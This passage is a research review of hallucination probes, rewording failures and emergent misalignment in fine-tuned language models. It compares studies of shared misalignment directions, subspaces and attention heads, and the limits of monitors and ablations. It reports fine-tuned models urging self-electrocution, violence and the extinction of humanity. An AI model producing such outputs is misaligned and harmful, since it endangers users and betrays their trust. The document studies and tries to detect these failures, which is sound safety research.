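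Style could also explain why some probes fail to transfer between datasets. Cho and colleagues found that a TruthfulQA probe had an AUROC of 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, worse than guessing. A probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, and the two probes' directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.08. The datasets may involve different kinds of falsehood. The directions could also differ in a model with a single truth direction, if the TruthfulQA probe partly detects hedging and the HaluEval probe partly detects ChatGPT's invented answers. Testing this would require matching the style of true and false answers in both datasets.

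### Factuality and faithfulness

Researchers often distinguish errors of fact from errors of faithfulness, in which an answer departs from the user's request or the supplied text, or contradicts itself. In *Two Birds with One Stone*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) claim that the two kinds of error share a region of activation space. They measured factuality with TruthfulQA and faithfulness with PDTB-based questions about how parts of a text relate to each other.

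They offer a proof that the shared region must exist, but it assumes what it sets out to prove. It supposes that if v is any point in the factual region and u any point in the faithful region, then every point

λv + (1 − λ)u, with λ from 0 to 1,

lies in both regions. Setting λ to 1 gives v itself, so every factual point is also faithful. Setting it to 0 gives the reverse. The assumption therefore makes the two regions identical, and says nothing about whether real models satisfy it.

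Wang and colleagues trained probes on every attention head, using both datasets, and selected the heads that ranked highly for both. They then built steering vectors from clusters in which the two kinds of activation overlapped. The resulting method, SPACE, improved both scores in all the models they tested.

| Model and method | Faithfulness score | Factuality score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, unchanged | 17.4 | 57.6 |
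| With TruthX, designed for factuality | 5.8 | 63.6 |
| With CAD, designed for faithfulness | 20.0 | 54.2 |
| With SPACE | 26.1 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct, unchanged | 26.5 | 54.8 |
| With SPACE | 44.6 | 75.8 |

SPACE had examples of both kinds of error, so it could have learned a separate correction for each and applied them together. The two corrections can also use the same attention heads but different directions, because one head often writes to 128 dimensions. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the methods designed for one kind of error made the other worse. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-LLM-7B on one task also reduced its score on the other.

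### Errors the model does not mark

A monitor can detect an error from a model's activations only if those activations differ from the ones for correct answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that this difference is often missing. They cite the poor transfer of truth probes and studies of wrong answers that models give with high internal confidence. They also cite an attempt to train models to confess their failures. The models learned to admit intentional violations of safety rules, but this did not carry over to hallucinations. This result would be surprising if both kinds of failure had the same internal signal, although the experiment measured what the models wrote, not their activations.

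Yona and colleagues distinguish calibration from discrimination. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and gives every answer a confidence of 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the wrong answers. In published tests on realistic factual questions, confidence measures usually distinguish right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85.

In a simulation, a model starts with an error rate of 25% and declines to answer when its confidence is low. With an AUROC of 0.71, reducing the error rate to 5% means losing 52% of the correct answers. The loss is still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and it falls below 5% only at 0.95 or more.

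When a probe transfers poorly to a second dataset, a new probe trained on that dataset often works, so poor transfer does not show that the signal is missing. Cho and colleagues also report a case where activations reveal errors that confidence does not. On TruthfulQA, asking Qwen2-7B how likely an answer was to be true gave an AUROC of 0.48, while a simple classifier using its activations reached 0.93. On SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, asking the model worked about as well as using the activations. The training text probably contains many corrections of popular misconceptions but few corrections of mistakes about obscure facts, so Yona and colleagues' argument is stronger for obscure facts, their main concern.

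Wrong answers also differ in how stable they are. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, gave 16 models the same questions with the answer options or worked examples reordered, or the text paraphrased. They called a question stable if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt had at least an 80% chance of producing the same answer.

Most errors on TruthfulQA stayed the same when the prompt changed, while many on Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, did not. Overall accuracy does not measure this stability. Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct both scored about 35% on Med-HALT, but Llama2-13B-Chat changed its answer to 61% of questions under at least one change of prompt, compared with 31% for Llama3-8B-Instruct.

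Ganesh and colleagues then tested four common hallucination detectors, which mostly measure uncertainty. Across three benchmarks, the detectors' average scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of 12 comparisons, but in only six between right and wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, none of the four separated right answers from wrong ones. The comparison used one average per model, so it may miss differences between individual answers. Still, it supports the idea that factual errors include both guesses and persistent misconceptions, and that a direction for uncertainty would mainly detect the guesses.

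### The local dimension of false answers

In 2024, Yin and colleagues proposed the local dimension of a model's activations as a more general sign of falsehood than a truth direction. The estimated dimension was higher for false answers than for true ones, although the variety of final words may have contributed to the difference. Human-written answers also had a lower estimated dimension than untruthful model answers at every position in the text, with a sharp drop near the end.

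A later test by Cho and colleagues found a much weaker effect. On TruthfulQA, the local dimension had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.58, hardly better than guessing, while Yin and colleagues had reported about 0.75 on other questions. Yin and colleagues used answers that the model wrote itself, whereas Cho and colleagues used answers from a dataset. A model may write a wrong answer when it is uncertain, and the higher dimension could reflect that uncertainty, which may be absent when the model reads a misconception. The local dimension might therefore help detect wrong guesses, but it does not seem to be a general sign of falsehood.

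### Correct answers lost after rewording

A model may answer a question correctly but fail when someone rewords it. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, studied such failures in Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B. They rewrote each of 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU using six families of rewrites. Three families change the sentence structure, for instance from "the king signed the treaty" to "it was the king who signed the treaty". The other three add distracting or redundant material. Qwen failed on 193 of the 2,394 rewrites of questions it had originally answered correctly, and Gemma failed on 185 of 2,568.

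Hu and colleagues predicted these failures from three numbers:

- The answer margin is the model's score for the right option minus its score for the best wrong option, on the original question.
- The displacement is the distance between the last token's activations for the original question and the rewrite, at a chosen layer.
- The gain is the same distance at a later layer, divided by the displacement.

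They measured displacement and gain between layers 52 and 54 of Qwen's 64 layers, and between layers 38 and 45 of Gemma's 60. For each test, they trained a simple classifier on five families and tested it on the sixth, using different questions. The average AUROC was 0.953 for Qwen and 0.910 for Gemma, compared with 0.869 and 0.787 for the answer margin alone. Adding the rewrite's family as an input did not improve the classifier's predictions.

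The predictor also worked among rewrites of the same question, which all have the same original margin. Hu and colleagues compared pairs of failed and successful rewrites, and the failed rewrite had the larger displacement in 68% of pairs and the larger gain in 78%. In a search for new rewrites that would cause errors, candidates selected using the predictor failed 20% of the time, compared with 2.5% for candidates with low predicted risk.

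The MMLU scores may be too high because Hu and colleagues chose the layers using the same data. On ReClor, a set of reading and reasoning questions, the predictor's AUROC for Qwen was 0.926, lower than the 0.956 for the margin alone, though this comparison included only 15 failures. In an AI-assisted check of 600 MMLU rewrites, none of those that changed the sentence structure met a strict standard for preserving the task. Some "failures" may therefore be reasonable answers to a changed question, although the predictor did about equally well on the rewrites that passed and those that did not.

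### Parallel and perpendicular changes

Displacement and gain are based on lengths, so they do not include the direction in which the activation moved. To study the direction, Hu and colleagues split the change at the later layer into two parts. Let δ₁ be the difference between the rewrite's activation and the original's at the earlier layer, and δ₂ the difference at the later layer. Then

δ₂ = (1 + q)δ₁ + r,

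where q describes how much the original difference has grown or shrunk, and r is at right angles to δ₁. If ρ is the length of r divided by the length of δ₁, then

gain² = (1 + q)² + ρ².

For example, suppose δ₁ = (10, 0) and δ₂ = (8, 6). The part of δ₂ parallel to δ₁ has length 8, the perpendicular part has length 6, and the total length is 10, so the gain is 1. The lengths would be the same if δ₂ were (8, −6). But if the answer margin starts at 2 and falls by 0.5 for every unit increase in the second coordinate, it ends at −1 in the first case, giving a wrong answer, and at 5 in the second, giving a right one.

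In Qwen, the squared gain was on average 0.44 higher for failed rewrites than for successful rewrites of the same question, and the squared perpendicular part was 0.38 higher. Hu and colleagues then changed only the direction of the perpendicular part, keeping its length, the parallel part and the gain the same. For each of 44 questions, they replaced this direction in a failed rewrite with the one from a successful rewrite, which repaired 75% of the failures. Random directions that changed the activation by the same amount repaired about 39%. The reverse replacement made 34% of successful rewrites fail, compared with about 1% for random directions.

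These experiments show that the direction of the change affects the answer, even when all the lengths stay the same. But both rewrites in each exchange came from the same question, so the result does not show that one direction works for many questions.

### Repairs and the order of the answers

Hu and colleagues tested the directions more strictly on new ReClor questions, with three other families of rewrites: paraphrases, grammatical changes and irrelevant additions. For each case, they calculated the difference between the output of Qwen's layer 54 attention block for the original question and for the rewrite. They then added this difference, the case's own repair direction, back while the model processed the rewrite.

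They first tested single-block repairs on all rewrites, including those that caused no failure, and found no clear average benefit. The same edit can also undo a rewrite that happened to help. They then focused on failures, set a new rule for choosing the block, and applied it to new questions. Editing along a failure's own direction repaired 13 of 27 failures, while random directions repaired none in 108 attempts.

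A repair direction might simply push the model towards the letter of the right answer. To check this, Hu and colleagues presented each question with the options in four orders. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly in every order before rewording. This left 37 failures from 32 rewrites of 23 questions. For each failure, they compared its own repair direction with four random directions and with four directions from other questions whose right answer had the same letter. All the edits had the same length.

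| Direction added | Failures repaired |
|---|---|
| The case's own direction | 16 of 37 |
| Another question's, same answer letter | 10 of 148 attempts |
| Another question's, different answer letter | 4 of 148 attempts |
| Random | 0 of 148 attempts |

A question's own direction succeeded 43% of the time, while directions from other questions with the same answer letter succeeded 7% of the time, so information about the letter does not explain most of the effect. But the researchers did not require the directions from other questions to come from failures or to work on the questions they came from. The comparison therefore cannot rule out a weaker repair direction that many failures share.

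The order of the options also affected which rewrites caused failures. Of the 32 rewrites that caused a failure, 28 did so in only one of the four orders, three in two orders, one in three orders, and none in all four. Most of these failures therefore depend on a particular combination of wording and option order. Rewording does not seem to put the model into a general failure state that persists when the options are reordered.

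### Shared predictors without a shared direction

A predictor can work for many failures even if they share no direction. Suppose 100 rewrites each move an activation by 10 units, but along 100 directions at right angles to each other. If all the questions have the same answer margin and all the changes have the same gain, the predictor gives every rewrite the same risk. Yet reversing the change along one direction would repair at most one failure. The three numbers measure how close the model was to a wrong answer and how far its activation moved, so they help find fragile answers but do not provide a common correction.

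The directions in real models are somewhat related. Hu and colleagues compared 48 correction vectors in Gemma, each pointing from a rewrite's activation to the original's. The average cosine was 0.47 within a family of rewrites and 0.34 between families. At this similarity, one direction would account for more than a third of the vectors' total squared length. However, half of the vectors came from rewrites that Gemma answered correctly, so the shared part may reflect how rewording affects activations in general.

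Hu and colleagues also tested whether the common part helps repair failures. They took a correction from another question and built its mirror image, which keeps the component along the recipient's own correction and reverses everything else. If the rest of the borrowed correction contained a shared repair direction, reversing it should have made the correction less effective. But when the correction came from another family, the mirror image reduced the later displacement more than the borrowed correction did in 38 of 48 cases. Among failed rewrites, the borrowed corrections repaired 5 of 96 attempts and their mirror images repaired 3, too few to show a difference.

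## Misalignment spread by narrow fine-tuning

When Hu and colleagues repaired errors caused by rewording, a repair taken from one question seldom worked on another. A shared direction seems more likely in emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad examples such as wrong medical advice. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice are similar internally, but researchers disagree about whether this similarity extends to models trained on insecure code.

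### The effect and its score

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of code with security flaws that the text didn't mention. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming. In some of its answers, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for wiping out humanity.

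*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, by Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf, describes the control for this experiment. When Betley's team presented nearly identical flawed code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the apparent intent behind the code seems to matter. Other researchers later produced broad misalignment with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports.

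To measure the effect, researchers ask the fine-tuned model open-ended questions. Another language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. An answer normally counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish.

The percentage of misaligned answers depends on which questions are asked and which answers are counted. Nadaf notes that Betley's team got misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% of the time on a set of 48 fixed in advance. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The rate was 6.6% of coherent answers, 4.8% of all answers, or 4.0% of all answers if those written as code could not count as misaligned. Rates are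 therefore comparable between models within a study, but not across studies.

Some of the reported effects are also fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly misaligned and realigned models. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but found that both it and its reversal were very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. A little good data seemed to realign models quickly, but most of that speed disappeared when the researchers controlled for answer length.

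### Which answers change

Misalignment from narrow fine-tuning spreads unevenly across topics. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Fewer than 5% of the original model's answers were misaligned, compared with over 40% after this training. The model trained on career advice did worst on questions about safety and harm, which were closest to its training data. It also gave misaligned answers, though less often, to questions about its worldview and about everyday relationships.

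Where misalignment spreads depends more on the type of task than on the subject. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), models trained as bad tutors were much more misaligned on tutoring prompts, in any subject, than models trained to write bad critiques.

Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, then tested them on prompts outside the subject of the training data. If a model showed a behaviour at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ after it, the score was

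Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

the rise as a share of the largest possible rise. The average was 0.233 for the harmful datasets and −0.023 for matched harmless ones. By model, it ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on ability tests, so part of its score may reflect lost competence.

The eight behaviours largely rose together. Across the 104 combinations of model and dataset, the participation ratio of the scores was 1.63, compared with 7.38 when Domingues and colleagues shuffled the behaviour labels. One component accounted for 77.5% of the variance, and the next, which mostly reflected deception, accounted for 9.8%.

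This result describes scores rather than activations, so it is weaker evidence for a few shared directions than it looks. Eight separate internal directions would give the same result if they all grew with the strength of the training. Domingues and colleagues also subtracted each dataset's average profile before the calculation, so the figure mainly shows that a model more prone to one behaviour is more prone to the others. It does not show that different datasets cause the same mix of behaviours, and often they do not. Fine-tuning on insecure code gave an average score of 0.00 across the models on Betley's eight questions, but raised discrimination by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

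### The claim of a common direction

In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues proposed that models misaligned by different data converge on the same direction. For each fine-tuned model, they calculated the mean-difference direction between misaligned and aligned answers. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that most cosine similarities between directions from different datasets were above 0.8.

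Drake and Eberstadt report that Soligo's team also took the direction from one fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, steered the original model with it, and ablated it from that version and two others. The direction affected misalignment in models it did not come from, which is the kind of evidence needed to show that different failures share directions. But all the fine-tuned versions came from the same original model.

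Li and colleagues point out that the medical, financial and sports training sets also share a format, in which someone asks for advice and gets a bad answer. But in the insecure code data, the user supplies an unfinished program and the answer completes it. Li and colleagues therefore extracted directions from versions of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct trained on other kinds of data, and compared the directions at every layer.

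| Model | Training sets compared | Mean cosine | Range over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and odd tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
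| Qwen | Medical advice and odd tastes as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The "odd tastes" are unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They are harmless, but training on them can also cause emergent misalignment. Li and colleagues put them into code by writing functions that return the same statements. Reformatting a dataset this way cut the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average.

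The comparison between medical advice and its code version is the most informative because the two have the same content. Their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.46, so only 21% of one direction's squared length lies along the other. Format therefore strongly affects the direction, as well as how much misalignment appears.

Format could also affect the measurement. Models trained on code often answer ordinary questions with code. In one test by Drake and Eberstadt, only 26% of a code-trained model's answers were prose. If a model's misaligned and aligned answers contain different amounts of code, the mean difference will partly separate code from prose. Two models could then share a direction for harmful intent even though their mean differences have a low cosine similarity.

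*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) has a stronger form of this problem. It fine-tuned models from four families on insecure code and found that one mean-difference direction separated aligned from misaligned activations with 99.6% accuracy. But it measured misalignment by whether the models included code in their answers to 115 questions that did not call for any. A direction from a model trained on secure code did not separate the activations, which suggests that the insecurity of the code matters, but a direction that predicts unwanted code may still have little to do with malice.

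### Ablating another model's direction

Li and colleagues then ablated directions in the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Without ablation, 4.48% of its answers were misaligned. Ablating its own direction at layer 32 reduced the share to 1.30%, while ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

The increase is surprising because two directions with a cosine of −0.04 are almost at right angles, so ablating one removes less than 0.2% of the other's squared length. If the insecure-code direction were irrelevant to the medical model, the rate should have stayed near 4.5%. The medical model's activations along that direction may have been limiting its misalignment, or the ablation may have disturbed the model more generally. Ablating random directions of comparable effect would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison did not include this control.

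The experiment tested one pair of models at one layer. It is still a clear counterexample to the broadest version of the convergence claim, because a monitor or correction built from the insecure-code model would have made the medical model worse.

### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues propose that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, strongest on prompts that resemble the training data. To test this, they took 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They kept only the 822 that a small model answered harmfully when told to be evil, to ensure that a harmful answer was possible.

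The researchers ran the training prompts through the model before fine-tuning and averaged the activations to find their centre. They measured each test prompt's distance from that centre as one minus the cosine between the prompt's activations and the centre. After fine-tuning, a judge rated the harmfulness of the model's answer to each test prompt. The researchers then sorted the test prompts by distance, put them into groups of up to 20, and averaged the ratings within each group.

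Groups of prompts closer to the fine-tuning data got more harmful answers. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the mean rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The −0.73 comes from the best layer for each model, and the correlation for single prompts must be weaker, since averaging over a group removes much of the noise. For the advice datasets, closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which left more room for a harmful answer. Prompts closer to the insecure code did not tend to be more open-ended, but the correlation with harmfulness held there too.

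The result can be used to predict where misalignment will appear, but it is compatible with a single shared direction. Suppose fine-tuning moves every activation along the same direction v, by 10 units for prompts near the training data and by 1 unit for distant ones. Harmfulness would then fall with distance from the training data, even though movement along one direction caused all of it.

Li and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning does not give the model a generally evil persona. If it did, they reason, a model told to be evil should show the same pattern. They compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the same models before fine-tuning, which were either instructed to be evil or shown eight evil answers. The mean correlation with distance was −0.75 for fine-tuning, −0.08 for the instruction and +0.43 for the examples.

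However, the correlations behind these averages differ greatly between models. With the evil instruction, the correlation was +0.69 in Gemma and −0.66 in Olmo. Fine-tuning Olmo gave −0.65, so an explicit evil persona produced the same pattern there as fine-tuning. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against the persona account.

Neither the distance measure nor the mean-difference direction reliably predicted how small changes to a prompt would affect the answers. The researchers added random tokens to Betley's eight questions or paraphrased them, which changed how harmful the answers were. Distance had almost no correlation with these changes in harmfulness. For the mean-difference direction, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.69.

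A direction fitted by regression did better, at 0.33 to 0.75. Li and colleagues fitted it to the model's activations from before fine-tuning, to predict how harmful each answer would be afterwards. So a single direction can help predict one fine-tuned model's behaviour, but they fitted a new one for each model and dataset.

### A subspace that exists before fine-tuning

Nadaf looked for shared structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model wrote a response under a neutral instruction. It then read that response twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as careful. Because the response was identical both times, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker.

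Nadaf did this with 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. For each domain, he kept the four directions that captured most of the differences, which span a four-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional activation space.

To compare two such subspaces, let u₁ to u₄ be perpendicular unit vectors that span one, and v₁ to v₄ the same for the other. Their overlap is

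(1/4) · Σ cos²(uᵢ, vⱼ), summed over all 16 pairs.

The overlap is 1 if the two subspaces are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. It is 0.5 if they share two of their four directions and the remaining directions are perpendicular, or if every direction in one subspace is tilted 45 degrees from the other subspace.

The mean overlap between domains was 0.513, and the six pairs ranged only from 0.479 to 0.545. Random subspaces would overlap by 4/5,120, or 0.00078, but that level is easy to exceed because activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Some of the overlap also comes from the design, since every domain contrasted a reckless speaker with a careful one. Subspaces for writing style, extracted in the same way, overlapped even more, at 0.801.

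The recklessness subspaces could therefore have reflected style instead of recklessness. To check, Nadaf combined the four domains into one eight-dimensional core for recklessness and another for style. The two overlapped by 0.182, so the recklessness core is partly stylistic, but about 82% of it lies outside the style core. The recklessness core's overlap with a core for topic was 0.097.

### Removing and adding the subspace

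Nadaf then tested whether this subspace matters for emergent misalignment. The interventions on activations used a version of it at three layers.

| Intervention | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it from activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% misaligned | 27.7% with nothing removed, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Remove it from activations after fine-tuning | 36% less misalignment | No reduction with a random subspace |
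| Add it to the original model's activations | Up to 45.4% misaligned | No misalignment with a random vector |
| Remove it from the weight updates | 26.6% misaligned | 26.7% with nothing removed |

As the strength of the addition rose, the rate of misaligned answers went from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers stayed coherent. Since the original model had received no harmful training, the subspace alone was enough to produce misaligned answers.

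Removing the subspace during fine-tuning gave the strongest result, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. Its score for giving the reckless advice it was trained on fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf computed this score from the same alignment ratings, so it had to fall if the model became aligned everywhere. We therefore can't tell whether the intervention removed something specific to broad misalignment or the model's ability to play a bad character at all. The random subspace had the same number of dimensions but probably held much less of the activations' variance, so removing it would have disturbed the model less.

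Disrupting the model's usual assistant character does not explain the effect of removing the subspace. The subspace overlaps with a direction associated with that character, at a mean cosine of 0.565, but when Nadaf took out the overlapping part and repeated the experiment, the rate was again 0.0%.

Removing the direction after fine-tuning works less well, eliminating about a third of the misalignment here. In other experiments, ablating a model's own direction eliminated about 71% of it in Li and colleagues' Olmo model and about half in one of Drake and Eberstadt's Qwen models, where the rate fell from 21% to 10%. A fine-tuned model seems to have other ways of producing misaligned answers.

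Editing the weights after fine-tuning did not work at all. In one attempt, Nadaf subtracted the part of the weight change that lay in the subspace, but that part was only 0.3% of the change. In another, he edited the weights that write to the residual stream so that they could no longer write into the subspace. When he then added the subspace's vector to the activations, it took no more of the vector to bring misalignment back in the edited model than in the unedited one, and about 97% of the subspace had formed again where he had cleared it.

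Pushing a model away from a misaligned direction during training can increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while fully fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% in Qwen2.5-32B and from about 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter version. Using random directions instead did not raise it. Removing a direction sets the component along it to zero, while a constant push can make that component negative. Drake and Eberstadt explain the rise as training compensating for the push. Removing a direction and pushing away from it could therefore have opposite effects, although the two corrections seem similar.

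### How far the subspace result extends

All of Nadaf's experiments used one instruction-tuned model, so they can't show whether the subspace came from the original training text or from the later training that made the model an assistant.

The evidence for insecure code is particularly thin. Nadaf calculated the first update that fine-tuning would make to the weights, and how strongly it would favour misaligned answers over aligned ones. In 69% of 75 groups of questions, insecure code produced a stronger push towards misaligned answers than the same code presented as teaching material. But the difference was only about 7% of the push they shared, and when he adjusted for the size of the update, ordinary chat data produced a slightly stronger push than either.

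After training, the difference between the two datasets had disappeared or reversed. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The model behind the 27.7% figure was evidently trained on advice. So Nadaf did not show that removing the subspace extracted for code prevents the misalignment that insecure code causes.

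The evidence of sharing is much stronger for models fine-tuned on advice. Nadaf compared how fine-tuning had shifted the activations of three published models, trained on medical, financial and sports advice. After he removed the part common to any fine-tuning, the shifts had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random weight changes of matching size. Training on financial advice also made misaligned answers to medical questions more likely, and training on medical advice did the same for financial questions.

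He also spread a fixed amount of bad data over all four domains. By his main measure, the probability of misaligned answers, this had more effect than adding the weight changes from four separate fine-tunes. When he subtracted the change in the probability of aligned answers, the summed weight changes had more effect. The rate of misaligned answers, 26.9%, was not reliably higher than the single-domain average of 15.4%. Spreading bad data over more subjects does not seem to reduce misalignment, but it is unclear whether it increases it.

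### The same attention heads

If different datasets produce the same direction, the same parts of the network may be responsible. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for these shared parts in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on medical, financial and sports advice.

They computed a misaligned direction for each version at layer 23. Then they took one attention head's output from the fine-tuned model, put it into the original model, and measured how far the layer 23 activation turned towards that direction. They repeated this for all 368 heads in the earlier layers and kept the five with the largest effect in each version.

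Three heads appeared in all three top-five lists. If each list were a random choice from 368 heads, the expected number of heads in all three would be less than 0.001. Most of the selected heads were within a few layers of layer 23, which makes chance overlap more likely, but even if the lists were drawn from only the 96 heads in the nearest six layers, the expected number would be about 0.014.

The researchers next replaced the five heads' outputs with those of the original model while the fine-tuned model wrote its answers.

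| Training data | Unchanged | Five selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent. The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones, so the comparison is good evidence that particular heads contribute to misalignment. The evidence is less clear for the medical model, where the selected heads had an effect only 10.6 percentage points larger than the random ones. All the rates come from nine questions, with 16 answers to each.

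Haseeb and Tahir also moved the outputs of the three common heads from one fine-tuned model to another. Using prewritten answers, they measured whether the recipient still preferred a misaligned answer to an aligned one. The transferred outputs had 59% to 119% of the effect of the recipient's own. The heads are therefore partly interchangeable, at least between models fine-tuned from the same parent.

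Some of the similarity may come from the method. The researchers computed all three directions from the same answers, which the medical model wrote. The three models also had nearly identical training settings. Neither this comparison nor Nadaf's comparison of finished models included a model trained on code.

### Shared shifts in activations

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, did include one. They measured how fine-tuning changes a model's activations on the training prompts, and whether it changes activations on unrelated test prompts in the same way. They used three combinations of model and test questions. Two of the models were trained on financial advice and one on insecure code, and all were based on 32-billion-parameter Qwen models.

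They applied PCA to the changes that fine-tuning caused on the training prompts, then used the leading components to rebuild the change for each test prompt. With 128 components, the rebuilt and actual changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9 at the last token of the prompt. Fine-tuning therefore shifts the representations of unrelated prompts largely within the same subspace as those of the training prompts, which helps to explain why the effects of narrow fine-tuning spread.

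That subspace is not especially small. The cosine kept rising as the number of components increased from 1 to 128, and a cosine of 0.7 leaves about half of the squared length unexplained. The changes also include the other effects of fine-tuning, such as altering the style of the answers. Zhang and colleagues did not fine-tune on harmless data for comparison, so some of the shared change may have nothing to do with misalignment.

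They also found that when a prompt's original activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts, its activations changed in a more similar way. At layer 32, this overlap explained about 84% of the variation in similarity, compared with about 3% for overlap with random directions. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding about distance and gives a possible reason for it, which is that fine-tuning tends to have similar effects on prompts that the model represents similarly. But each test compared a model with itself, so these results don't show that fine-tuning on financial advice and on insecure code moves activations in the same directions.

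### Small weight changes and full fine-tuning

The method of fine-tuning may explain some of the disagreement about code. Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, while LoRA leaves them fixed and trains a much smaller addition to each weight matrix. The rank of that addition limits how many independent directions it can use. Nadaf, Zhang's group, and Haseeb and Tahir all used LoRA, but Li and colleagues fully fine-tuned their 12 main models, including the Olmo models that produced the cosine of −0.04.

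Drake and Eberstadt compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code. After LoRA, 3.41% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.34% after full fine-tuning, which was about the same as after training on secure code. LoRA also moved activations towards a misaligned direction (cosine 0.11), while full fine-tuning moved them away from it (cosine −0.10).

The signs of these movements are less certain than their order. On a separate set of answers, both methods moved the model away from the direction, but LoRA moved it much less. One of the five LoRA runs also produced no more misalignment than its secure-code control.

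The weight changes show a similar difference. After LoRA training on insecure code, the share of the weight change along the misaligned direction was 3.68 times the share expected by chance. It was 1.71 times chance after LoRA training on secure code, and about 1.4 times chance after full fine-tuning on either kind of code. With 5,120 dimensions, chance is about 0.02%, so even the largest of these shares is less than 0.1% of the total change. Drake and Eberstadt expected the same pattern for a direction they had built independently of their test data, but did not find it.

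They think a LoRA update has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so strengthening a misaligned character that the model can already represent, and that also writes insecure code, is easier. Full fine-tuning has room for a separate solution. In line with this, misalignment fell from 10.4% with rank 1 to 1.3% with rank 64. Models trained with higher ranks also fit the training data better, so rank may not be the only cause.

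Training on bad medical advice, unlike training on code, causes broad misalignment even with full fine-tuning. A fully fine-tuned medical model might use the misaligned direction while a fully fine-tuned code model does not, which would explain the low cosine similarity that Li and colleagues found. This is a guess, since Drake and Eberstadt did not test Olmo and found no such difference between fine-tuning methods in smaller Qwen models.

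### Whether the results conflict

The studies' results agree for models trained on medical, financial or sports advice, which have similar directions, similar shifts in activations and some of the same influential attention heads. The results for code differ, but the studies measured different things. Li and colleagues compared single directions in several Olmo and Qwen models after training, while Nadaf compared four-dimensional subspaces in one Qwen model before training.

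Both results could be right, because a four-dimensional subspace can contain four perpendicular directions. If training on medical advice moved one model along one of these directions and training on insecure code moved another model along a second, the two directions would have a cosine similarity of zero despite lying in the same subspace. Ablating one model's direction would not remove the other model's misalignment, but removing the whole subspace during training would prevent misalignment in both.

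It is also possible that fine-tuning on insecure code acts mostly outside the subspace. Nadaf's code subspace comes from descriptions of a reckless speaker, and a model can represent such a speaker without using that representation when it learns to write insecure code. If so, the sharing claim would hold for bad advice but not for emergent misalignment in general.
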